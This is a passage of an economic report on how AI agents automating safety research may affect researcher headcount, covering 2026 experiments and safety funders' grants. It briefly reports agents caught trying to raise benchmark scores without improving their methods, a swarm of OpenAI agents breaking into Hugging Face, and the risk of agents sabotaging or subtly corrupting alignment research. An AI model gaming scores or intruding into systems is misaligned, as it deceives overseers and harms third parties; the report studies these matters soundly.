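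Ramp also looked for signs that agents work without people. Freedom Bunker reported that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's share of ordinary card purchases. Ramp's economists concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI use. This is compatible with agents overtaking humans as OpenRouter's main source of tokens in February 2026, because an agent that someone starts on a weekday uses its tokens that day. Low Sunday use fits Koren and colleagues' argument that people's attention limits how much firms can use AI. It would also appear if agents answered customers' questions, since customers mostly write on weekdays, and customer-support teams' share of the AI spending Ramp could classify rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October.

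### If safety projects behaved like software

The studies of developers can replace some of the guesses in the safety example, in which a buyer with a fixed $35m paid for 100 projects of ten researcher-months each. The developers Demirer and colleagues studied produced 2.8 times as much code as before but only 1.3 times as many releases. Each safety project would now need 3.6 researcher-months if output per researcher rose as much as code did, or 7.7 if it rose only as much as releases did.

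| A safety study is like | Human months per project | Cost per project | Projects | Researcher-months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 3.6 | $221,000 | 158 | 565 |
| A software release | 7.7 | $304,000 | 115 | 886 |

Headcount falls by 44% in the first case and 11% in the second. Keeping everyone employed would take an ε of about 2.2 in the first case and 1.9 in the second. Because the steps after coding are slow, most of the jobs remain, but the buyer gets only 15% more research. People who expect safety research to expand greatly and people who expect few job losses are therefore making different assumptions about how well AI handles the rest of a project.

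A safety study probably falls between the two. Researchers often write new code for each study and don't have to maintain it for years, which suits AI. He and colleagues found that the tools raised output by 44% in code collections the company had started since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But a study also needs a question worth asking and an argument that the test measures what it claims to, while a routine software update needs little of either.

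Buyers of safety research will also find it harder than software companies to tell whether useful results have grown. Demirer and colleagues could compare commits with releases and app usage because millions of people choose which apps to open. A safety study may have a few dozen serious readers, and the harm it was meant to prevent may never happen, even without the study. Buyers may therefore be able to count the additional studies within months but have little evidence for years about whether more are worth paying for.

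## Experiments in automating safety research

The studies of software developers are only indirect evidence of how much of a safety project AI can do. In 2026 several groups tested this directly by giving AI agents research tasks and comparing their results with people's. The agents did well on tasks that already had a score to improve, but badly when they had to work out for themselves what a good answer would look like.

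### Raising a score

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent five days working on weak-to-strong supervision. In this problem, a weak AI model teaches a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it performs as well as it possibly could. Two Anthropic researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. The Claude copies reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including model training.

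Two researchers working eight hours a day for seven days would cost about $16,800 at $150 an hour, the rate in a later Anthropic study. The agents got much further for roughly the same money. But their best method did not work reliably on tasks the agents had not worked on, scoring 0.94 on maths and only 0.47 on coding. When Anthropic tried it on one of its own commercial models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic thinks this may reflect the limits of an early trial, since it tested only one idea at that scale. It had also chosen the problem because progress on it is easy to measure, which is unusual in alignment research.

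Other groups have used agents to repair specific faults in models. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) reduced faults such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, with very little human help. The largest study of this kind, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information, and measured each with three to five public benchmarks. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would improve a small model's scores.

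Each agent read other agents' survey of earlier research and proposed a method in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and posted the score where the other agents could see it. This went on for up to 48 hours. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains mostly held up in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

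### The comparison with 28 researchers

For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to design a method, which the team then built and tested. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for the ideas of six researchers. On three faults, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. But the scoring was harsh, because a method got zero unless it improved every benchmark.

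Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted one design each and could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts with noisy scores, so it is partly luck. Researchers at the leading laboratories might also have had more time and motivation. A fair comparison would have let people run experiments too. In the April study, two researchers did so for a week and the agents still easily outperformed them, but the researchers were only tuning existing methods.

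The difference in cost is large enough that most of these objections do not eliminate it. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would therefore cost $960, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. These figures exclude GPU time.

Chen and colleagues chose the benchmarks, and before accepting each one they read roughly 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers to make sure it measured the right thing. They expect to replace benchmarks as models improve and the old ones become too easy. All ten of the agents' winning methods made the model worse at following precise instructions, by up to 12 percentage points. The methods still passed the check on general abilities because its samples were too small to rule out chance. An AI monitor also caught the agents trying to raise their scores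 without improving their methods in 39 of 1,601 attempts, though none of these became a reported result.

Chen and colleagues then started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Every run had access to the same survey of published research, so people's earlier work still helped. But once a benchmark and published research exist, an experienced researcher's suggestion seems to add little, which means that σ, or how easily AI replaces human hours, is high for this kind of work.

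A laboratory might soon use agents this way on its own products. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%. Those figures cover only the ten faults, and nobody has tested whether the gains would last through further training on other tasks.

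### Answering an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a harder kind of task, which was to investigate the main research questions from two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but were not yet public. One asked how far people can control the personas a language model adopts. The other asked how to detect when a model's inputs no longer resemble its training data. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and rented GPUs. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

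The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in three times: to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for clearer writing. The graders found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and similar to their own early ideas.

Even so, they scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small tests with hand-picked or artificial data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting again, and ended up with long, hard-to-read papers about what had not worked.

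Neither agent spent even half of its $3,000, so both could have used more AI, but that did not make up for the judgement they lacked. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used up its budget in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes. σ therefore looks low for open questions, at least with mid-2026 models.

The evidence is thin because grading takes experts days, so Kirgis and colleagues covered only two papers. The graders knew they were reading an AI's work, and each had already answered the question in a different way. Some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, as they acknowledge. But the graders were confident in their verdicts.

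Before the results came in, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their coauthors for predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, which didn't happen. The median forecast was a 30% chance that the agents would produce an acceptable paper. Even people who study AI agents for a living underestimated the agents' engineering ability, so they could also be underestimating how soon agents will do the rest of the research.

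### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for its whole research organisation, which includes safety.

In the six months before the announcement, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. By mid-August the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents and does not mean that each agent replaces a researcher.

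Some human work has still disappeared. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one stopped holding them. The agents turned out to be good at explaining internal systems, a job people expect to last because it depends on local knowledge.

The intern is also expensive. OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $12,600 in a month of 21 working days. That is about half the $25,000 monthly cost of a researcher in the safety example, and about fifteen times what the software company in the previous section spent per developer. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower, but an outside group would pay close to the listed price.

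If the tools halve the human time in the example project to five researcher-months, and each of those months comes with $12,600 of AI use, the project costs $288,000, compared with $250,000 under light AI use. The AI spending offsets much of the saving on salaries. Keeping everyone employed would still take twice as many projects, but because the price falls less, that would require an ε of about 3.6, up from 2.1. Heavy use of agents can therefore be bad for headcount even when it replaces no more human time than light use would, unless the extra spending makes each project worth more.

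### Africa's four kinds of work

These results are a partial test of Africa's March 2026 forecast for the four types of alignment research.

| Kind of work | Example | Africa's forecast | Results since |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specified execution | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | Almost complete automation within 6–12 months | Agents did the engineering for two studies, but at OpenAI people still stepped in often |
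| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for one particular ability | Uneven progress, slower in theory than in machine learning | Agents found good fixes where benchmarks existed and failed on two open questions |
| Formalisation | Defining deception precisely enough to test for it | A twofold gain, with no sudden change for 18 months | No direct test; people chose the benchmarks |
| Strategic judgement | Deciding which risks the field should work on | Last to be automated | Agents at OpenAI did very little planning |

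Chen and colleagues' agents did well at devising a new way to train a model, which sounds like open-ended work, because someone had already built the benchmarks. Agents seem to take over a task once there is an easy and reliable way to score it, however creative the task looks. The first item on Africa's list of what makes work easy to automate is whether people can easily check the output.

Africa bases his advice to stop funding implementation on the forecast and on his finding that three of the five research agendas he looked at explicitly lacked precise enough questions. He also suggests, with low confidence, hiring many people with good research judgement.

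Funders have reasons to hesitate before they stop supporting implementers. Africa reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the field is short of smart people who can execute. The agents at OpenAI still needed frequent correction, and someone who can't implement a study may struggle to correct an agent that does it badly. People may also learn judgement partly by doing the work that Africa would stop funding. The study by Kirgis and colleagues isn't fully independent support for Africa's view, because he was one of its two graders.

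To see how his forecast would affect the labour share, take an invented split of the example project's ten researcher-months: four of specified execution, three of open-ended technical work, two of formalisation and one of strategic judgement. If agents do 90% of the execution, a third of the open-ended work and half of the formalisation, people's time falls to 4.4 months. At $5,000 of AI use for each month saved, the project costs $238,000 and the labour share falls from 71% to 46%. If agents also did nearly all of the open-ended work, people's time would fall to 2.7 months and the labour share to 33%. By the condition for tools that save human hours, further savings would add jobs only if ε were above 2.2 in the first case and 3 in the second.

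### Which results people can judge

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* attributes the same pattern to differences in how easily people can tell good work from bad. He ranks work that aims to raise a number as the easiest to judge, followed by empirical research and then conceptual research. Researchers already disagree about which existing alignment work is any good.

He also distinguishes between judging a piece of research by its content and judging it by how it was produced. Reviewers may have years of evidence that a trusted colleague is trying to get things right. They have much less such evidence about an AI system, so they have to rely more on the content of its draft. An AI-written study could therefore take longer to check than an equally good one by a person.

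The two graded papers fit this account. Both were empirical, and the graders could tell they were bad. But the graders had spent months on the same questions and still needed days to review the papers. Carlsmith is right that people can judge such work, but it takes them a lot of time.

He hopes that automating empirical research, which is easier, will help automate conceptual research. Laboratories could use many agents to run empirical studies of how to supervise AI systems, and some of those studies might produce better ways to evaluate conceptual work. If they do, the shortage of human reviewers would be temporary.

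Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even if no AI system sabotages the research and a solution exists, agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A laboratory would then be wrongly confident that its next model was safe. They expect this mainly in what they call fuzzy tasks, many of which are hard to supervise. If many agents share the same blind spot, more studies could make a wrong conclusion look better supported.

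### Ten times the results, the same reviewers

Suppose a buyer employs four reviewers and a proper review takes three working days. In a month of 21 working days they can check 28 studies. If agents raise output tenfold, to 280 studies a month, the buyer has several options, none of them very good:

- Hire 36 more reviewers.
- Check one study in ten and trust the rest.
- Give each study about two and a half hours.
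- Let AI systems do most of the checking.

Only the first option creates jobs, and it makes review the main expense. Three days of a reviewer's time cost $3,600 at $150 an hour, about three times what each of the Opus 4.8 agents in Kirgis and colleagues' main runs spent on AI use. For a buyer who pays for thorough review, automated research is therefore much more expensive than the AI spending alone suggests. Even so, review alone would employ few people. If it were the only human work left, a project that once took ten researcher-months would take three days of human work, and buyers would need to commission 70 times as many projects to keep the same number of people employed.

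Carlsmith describes a variation in which agents keep working while people read the results as they come out and step in only when they find a problem, so review doesn't hold up the research. But at ten times the output, reviewers would either fall further behind each month or read less carefully, and errors would get into later studies before anyone found them.

For known faults, Chen and colleagues avoided most of this work. People checked each benchmark once, and the agents then used it for about 150 attempts, so judging each attempt took very little human effort. With an open question, the reviewer has to think about each answer afresh. Checking is therefore most likely to limit research on the questions that buyers most want answered, and is probably no obstacle where they may soon have as many studies as they want.

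AI reviewers would remove the bottleneck if buyers trusted them. Hill thinks a middle course is possible, in which routine evaluation becomes abundant but high-stakes or context-dependent evaluation stays scarce. A buyer of safety research might let AI review routine benchmark runs but insist that a person review a study used to decide whether to release a model. That would create a lot of work for some senior people but little for anyone else.

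### A complement or a remainder

In all of these experiments, people chose the question and made the final judgement. This may make people more valuable. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and to limit how fast research can go. Chen and colleagues point out that when a fault is new or rare, agents have no measure to improve until someone notices the fault and builds a test for it. They also expect the search for fixes to slow down, because some faults may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and agents can't try hundreds of ideas on experiments that long. A researcher who can direct 20 agents is worth more than one who can run a single study. But employers competing for such people may simply pay them more, so a rise in the value of judgement doesn't by itself mean more jobs for people who exercise it.

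The other interpretation is that AI has not acquired judgement yet. Anthropic suggests that running very large numbers of cheap experiments may compensate for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying. Chen and colleagues propose automating the steps their study left to people, with one tool that turns a few examples of a new fault into a test and another that predicts which faults the next model will have. Africa acknowledges that better ways to check claims about alignment could suddenly make formalisation easy to automate, and that machines may turn out to be able to find taste by searching. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, sooner than a new human researcher could be trained to a senior level.

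The failed papers are the best experimental evidence that people are still needed, but they show only what two models could do in the summer of 2026. They provide little evidence about the trend, though early runs with less computation for reasoning went worse. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

Much depends on whether AI systems can learn to judge open-ended research. In the main runs, the agents had their own AI reviewers, which never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision and found many of the faults that the human graders later found. They were more lenient than the graders, mostly giving a weak reject where the graders gave a clear one, and an outside reviewing tool recommended accepting some early drafts. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. If AI reviewers could also recognise good work,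 developers could train agents on their verdicts, which would make open questions more like benchmarks. Giving the reviewers a mixture of strong and weak unpublished papers would be a fairly cheap way to test whether they can.

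## What safety funders and laboratories have paid for

Agents can now do most of the engineering in some safety studies. If the strong claim is right, funders and laboratories should commission many more studies and spend more on research overall. Spending has grown a lot, but most published totals mix safety research with other causes, and funders had reasons to spend more besides cheaper research.

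Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it directed over $1bn to all its causes in 2025, up more than 50%. By September 2026 it was on track to give away $2bn that year, according to Smith's interview with Berger, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026), one of its grantmakers expected about $1bn from Good Ventures to go to AI.

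The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on alignment. The fund has £27m, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, gave $7.6m in grants in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), and about $41m in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). By December 2026 it had approved $1bn of commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

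| Buyer | Period | Amount | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | Over $1bn | All causes, including global health and farm animals |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026 (expected) | About $2bn | All causes |
| Good Ventures, through Coefficient Giving | 2026 (expected) | About $1bn | AI, including policy work |
| Alignment Project | Since July 2025 | £27m | Alignment research |
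| OpenAI Foundation | 2024 | $7.6m | All causes |
| OpenAI Foundation | 2025 | About $41m | All causes |
| OpenAI Foundation | Eight months to December 2026 | $1bn committed | All causes |

Only the Alignment Project's £27m is entirely for safety research. AI laboratories, which probably employ more safety researchers than any other kind of funder, don't publish comparable figures.

### The $160m grant to Resolution

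In July 2026 Coefficient Giving agreed to give $160m to Resolution, a nonprofit founded a month earlier to work on alignment. Berger called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160m commitment* (2026). According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108m is firm, and the other $52m depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs.

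Resolution gives two reasons for starting now. It believes the best AI systems have only recently become able to make real progress on alignment theory, so a team that lets them do part of the reasoning can go much faster. It also notes that the field has more money. The Jevons argument relies on better tools, whereas more money is a demand shift. Coefficient was probably responding to both, and the size of the grant doesn't show how much each contributed.

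Resolution will spend the money on staff and computing. It is hiring theorists, engineers and operations staff at salaries well above what nonprofits and universities usually pay, though it won't match the shares that leading laboratories offer. It will also buy tokens for AI reasoning and GPUs for small and medium-sized experiments, but it doesn't plan any large training runs.

The effect on headcount depends on how Resolution divides the money between pay and compute. At the safety example's $25,000 a month, the conditional $52m would pay 173 researchers for a year if none of it went on compute. If each researcher also used $12,600 of AI a month, the level OpenAI reports for its median researcher, the money would cover 115. Resolution expects to need still more compute, more people or both later on, so it has not taken a side in the dispute.

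Coefficient made part of the grant depend on hiring, which suggests it wasn't sure Resolution could find people as fast as it could pay them. Funders often release large grants in stages, so this may be ordinary caution. But cheaper projects would not help an organization that struggles to find staff. Some of Resolution's recruits will come from other safety groups, which may not replace them.

### Teams and founders

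Safety funders were making grants of tens of millions of dollars before the 2026 experiments with research agents. Coefficient gave Redwood Research $36m in November 2025. FAR.AI, another nonprofit that does safety research, raised over $30m in 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Funders were therefore already willing to expand safety groups when people still did most of the work, though earlier coding tools may have made the grants a little more attractive.

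The money also paid for teams that could take on unexpected questions. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and OpenAI asked Redwood to help analyse the incident. Berger told Smith that this kind of expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". As with fellowships paid by the year, AI tools don't eliminate jobs on such a team before the grant comes up for renewal. The effect on headcount then depends on whether the funder decides that a smaller team would do.

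Coefficient Giving is also looking for people to start new organisations. *Project Tailwind*, its call for founders published by September 2026, says there are "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". The grantmaker who wrote the May post listed examples, including a credible scorecard of AI companies, more specialised outside auditors, and better ways to monitor the reasoning that models write down before they answer. According to the post, dozens of new projects need starting, and many of them have attracted few good applicants.

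The funder can name plenty of projects it would pay for, which is evidence against saturation, at least for now. Cheaper research would make those projects cheaper but wouldn't produce people to lead them. It could still help indirectly, because it is easier to start an organisation with four colleagues and some AI agents than with ten colleagues. The field might then gain many small organisations, but the effect on total headcount is uncertain.

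### How much of the OpenAI Foundation's $1bn is for safety

In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation promised to give away at least $1bn over the next year. Its money is for health research and for softening the effects of AI on jobs, the economy and mental health, especially children's, according to the Associated Press story that ran as WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Some headlines called it a drive for AI safety, but most of the grants the foundation has announced are for other things:

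- $100m for research on Alzheimer's disease and $250m for research on the economic effects of AI, according to an interview with Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now works for the foundation, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted
- more than $125m for public health data, announced by Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) in *Public Data for Health*
- $50m for 163 community nonprofits, listed in OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

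These come to at least $525m. If they all count towards the $1bn, no more than $475m is left for everything else.

Most of the foundation's money for safety research would have to come from its "AI resilience" programme, which Zaremba runs. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* divides the programme into defences against engineered pandemics, protection of critical computer systems, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. Only model safety clearly fits the definition of safety research used here. If the remaining $475m all went to resilience and was split equally among these four areas, model safety would get about $119m. That is a guess, and the true amount could be much lower or a few times higher.

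Even $119m would be a huge increase. In 2024 the foundation's safety grants included $1m to a fund at the Meridian Institute, which has since closed, and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley. In 2025 nearly all of its $41m went to 208 community groups. Cheaper research can't explain a rise of that size, because research did not become sixty times cheaper in two years. The foundation gained a 26% stake in OpenAI when the company restructured in October 2025, and at the end of that year it valued its shares and rights to shares at about $167bn. It then began hiring staff to give the money away.

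### The $40bn a year that has not arrived

Berger told Smith that AI wealth could soon add about $40bn a year to American philanthropy, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. He was using an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who expected the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create $370bn of new charitable assets. Giving away a tenth of that each year would come to $37bn. Stan (2026) stresses in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this is a projection and that nobody has committed the money.

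The $40bn would also be spread across every cause the new donors care about, including global health and animal welfare. If 1% went to safety, that would be $400m a year. Matching what Good Ventures expected to spend on AI in 2026 would take 2.5%.

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5tn. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) examines the terms of its charitable promises. The company has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74bn on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund, but has given no timetable for spending it. Employees have promised about $23bn in shares, which the company will match with shares of its own. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112bn at the listing price, but they can change their minds, and they can't sell for up to a year.

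The total changes with the share price. Excluding the founders' pledge, it fell from $156bn to $144bn in the first few days of trading. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, published by KSL. OpenAI probably won't list its shares before 2027, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

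The largest gifts Canelakes lists from Anthropic so far are for purposes other than safety research, such as $200m to study AI's effects on jobs and $150m for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits. Anthropic has also given $40m to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, which is policy work.

Expected money can still affect spending today. Berger said in July that Coefficient might grow a lot because it wanted to spend faster in response to these trends, and that month it raised its commitment to GiveWell, a charity that recommends global health projects, to $1bn. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, and he and his wife moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth. If their shares crashed, funders might cut safety research just when AI tools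 had made it cheaper than ever. Someone looking only at total spending would then wrongly conclude that lower prices had reduced demand.

### Too few grantmakers

Even the existing money is hard to spend. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants, and expected them to be directing more than $1bn a year soon. At $1bn, that is roughly $17m to $33m each. According to the May post, a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30m in the first year and possibly more than $100m. The post also says that when Coefficient hires one person fewer than it wanted, the money that person would have moved usually sits in an account for another year.

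At the safety example's prices, $30m a year pays for about 71 researchers before AI tools and 50 after. The example's funder, with its fixed $35m, lost about 25 researchers when the tools arrived. One more grantmaker could therefore create about twice as many jobs as that funder lost, if there were enough good groups to support. On these figures, a shortage of grantmakers limits headcount more than a low ε does, at least for a funder with unspent money.

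The shortage also affects ε. Suppose a funder's staff have time to investigate 100 projects a year. If each project gets cheaper, the funder still approves 100 and has money left over. Its ε is zero, and headcount in the example halves, as it does when senior researchers are the limit. If the staff instead investigate whole organisations and give each one a sum of money, the organisations can spend the savings on more projects, and ε is closer to 1. Coefficient does a good deal of both. More recently, it has also started finding gaps, recruiting founders and helping them get started. This takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and one of its teams closed an open call for proposals to make room for it.

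Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants when Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy, described a similar shortage of staff. He also said his team looked for grants it had missed and was surprised by how few excellent ones were ready to fund. Hiring more grantmakers would not have been enough then. Favaloro was writing before agents could do most of a study's engineering. Cheaper engineering should make it easier for a small group with a good idea to become fundable.

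### Could known groups take more money now?

A commenter on the May post, who had been a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, thought Coefficient could spend more without first hiring more staff. He thought Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could each use another $10m. The fund's temporary grantmakers look into applicants for a month or two and then move millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient could do it too.

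The grantmaker gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient likes might still have a funding gap:

- The group wants money from other funders so that it doesn't depend on one.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient's standard for returns.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and Coefficient can't check every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting in the queue for a review.

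Cheaper research would directly help only with the standard for returns. If projects cost 30% less and are as useful as before, some that just missed the standard will meet it, and Coefficient has unspent money to pay for them. A funder with unspent money can have an ε well above 1, because it can fund more projects without taking money from anything else. This is the most encouraging detail in the funders' accounts for anyone who expects cheaper research to raise headcount. But nobody outside Coefficient knows how many projects are just below the standard, and those projects would also have to wait in the queue.

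The commenter's five groups would use $50m in total, about 5% of what Good Ventures expected to spend on AI in 2026. Coefficient could probably have found that money quickly, and another reader pointed out that it had already funded almost all five, most of them within the past year. The objection shows that Coefficient could spend somewhat faster with its current staff, but not that the field could absorb several hundred million dollars more this way, because each further group is harder to find and assess.

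### A public fund with a set budget

The Alignment Project started in July 2025 with over £15m from the UK government, other governments, companies and charities. It grew to £27m because new partners joined, including OpenAI, which gave £5.6m. Nothing in the announcement connects the increase to cheaper research.

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Officials shortlisted 101 on criteria including relevance, feasibility and originality, worked with the applicants on their plans and budgets, and funded 60 after expert review. If all £27m went to those projects, each would get £450,000 on average, but the institute planned a second round, so the true average is probably lower.

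If all 101 shortlisted projects deserved funding and cost the same, the fund could have paid for them all on the same budget had each cost 41% less. It would have funded many more projects, but the same budget would have employed fewer people if most of the saving came from human hours. Some of the 41 rejected proposals presumably failed on quality, so lower costs would have led the fund to accept fewer than 41 of them.

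A government may raise the budget for the next round if ministers hear that 800 groups applied for 60 places. They would be responding mainly to the number of applicants and their own worries about AI, and little, if at all, to price. Berger told Smith that government institutes have also had trouble keeping staff, which limits how many projects they can oversee.

### How laboratories divide compute and staff

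Much less information is available about laboratories. The best-known promise came from OpenAI, which said in July 2023 that it would give its new "superalignment" team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after its two leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been struggling for compute, and *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never delivered the 20%.

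In a message after Anthropic's listing, Amodei said that the company would need to direct its talent "even more so than it has already" towards checking that its systems are safe, but he gave no numbers (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4bn from the listing, so any growth in its safety teams in 2027 would coincide with more money, greater concern about safety and better AI agents.

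To give safety research more compute, a laboratory can train smaller models, run fewer product experiments, serve fewer customers or buy more chips. Buying more chips is hardest for a company that is losing money. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9bn on revenue of about $10bn in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine. It would therefore have to pay for the chips with investors' money.

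Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 units of research compute and gives its safety team 50, enough for 100 projects. If AI tools halve the human time each project takes, the team has to run 200 projects to keep all its staff, so it needs another 50 units. Taking them all from other research would cut that research's compute by only about 5%, because the safety team's share was small to begin with.

To give the compute to safety, managers would have to believe that the second hundred safety projects are worth more than the last 5% of product research, which the same agents also make more productive. A laboratory that does this has probably changed its view of the risks, for instance after an accident or under pressure from regulators, and that would again be a shift in demand.

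### Why the totals do not reveal ε

Progress in AI caused most of these changes. More capable systems make research cheaper, raise the value of AI companies and therefore the wealth of many safety funders, and give people more to worry about. All three push spending up, and they happened within a couple of years of one another. Dividing the rise in spending by the fall in price would therefore give a high ε even if price had made no difference to buyers.

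Coefficient's growth across all causes gives a rough way to separate the effect of cheaper research from other reasons its safety grants grew. Its total giving was on course to double between 2025 and 2026. Its commitment to GiveWell rose too, although coding agents have done little to lower the cost of malaria nets or vaccine trials. Much of the growth in safety grants would therefore probably have happened without cheaper research. Tuna described two developments unrelated to the cost of safety studies. In remarks published by Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy, she said that she and her husband are approaching the rate at which they will spend down their fortune, and that Coefficient directed over $200m from other donors in 2025.

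If Coefficient's AI grants grew faster than its other grants, cheaper research could be the reason, but greater worry about AI would produce the same pattern. The comparison can therefore more easily show that price was unimportant than that it mattered.

Economists could learn more from the details of individual grants, especially how each grant is split between salaries and compute and how that split changes when the funder renews it. Suppose a group spends 70% of a $10m yearly grant on salaries. The funder then renews the grant at $15m a year, and the group spends 45% of it on salaries. In a list of grants, the group would appear to be growing. But its salary budget would have fallen from $7m to $6.75m, so at the same salaries it would employ slightly fewer people.

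Resolution's $52m is a good case to watch. If hiring goes well and Resolution draws most of the money for salaries, at least one organisation will have expanded both its use of AI tools and its research staff. If it draws the money mainly for tokens and GPUs, Coefficient will have funded more research without many more people.

Salary and compute figures would give the labour share and the headcount, but estimating ε also requires knowing what the funder would have bought at another price. The Alignment Project comes closest to having that information, because its officials hold budgets and expert reviews for 101 shortlisted projects. They could work out which rejected projects would have been worth funding if they had cost 20% or 40% less, provided they also checked whether the money would have been available. Coefficient could do the same with projects that narrowly miss its standard for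 returns. Either funder could also ask applicants to budget the same project with and without AI agents, which would show how much cheaper research has become for them.

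## Who safety organisations are hiring

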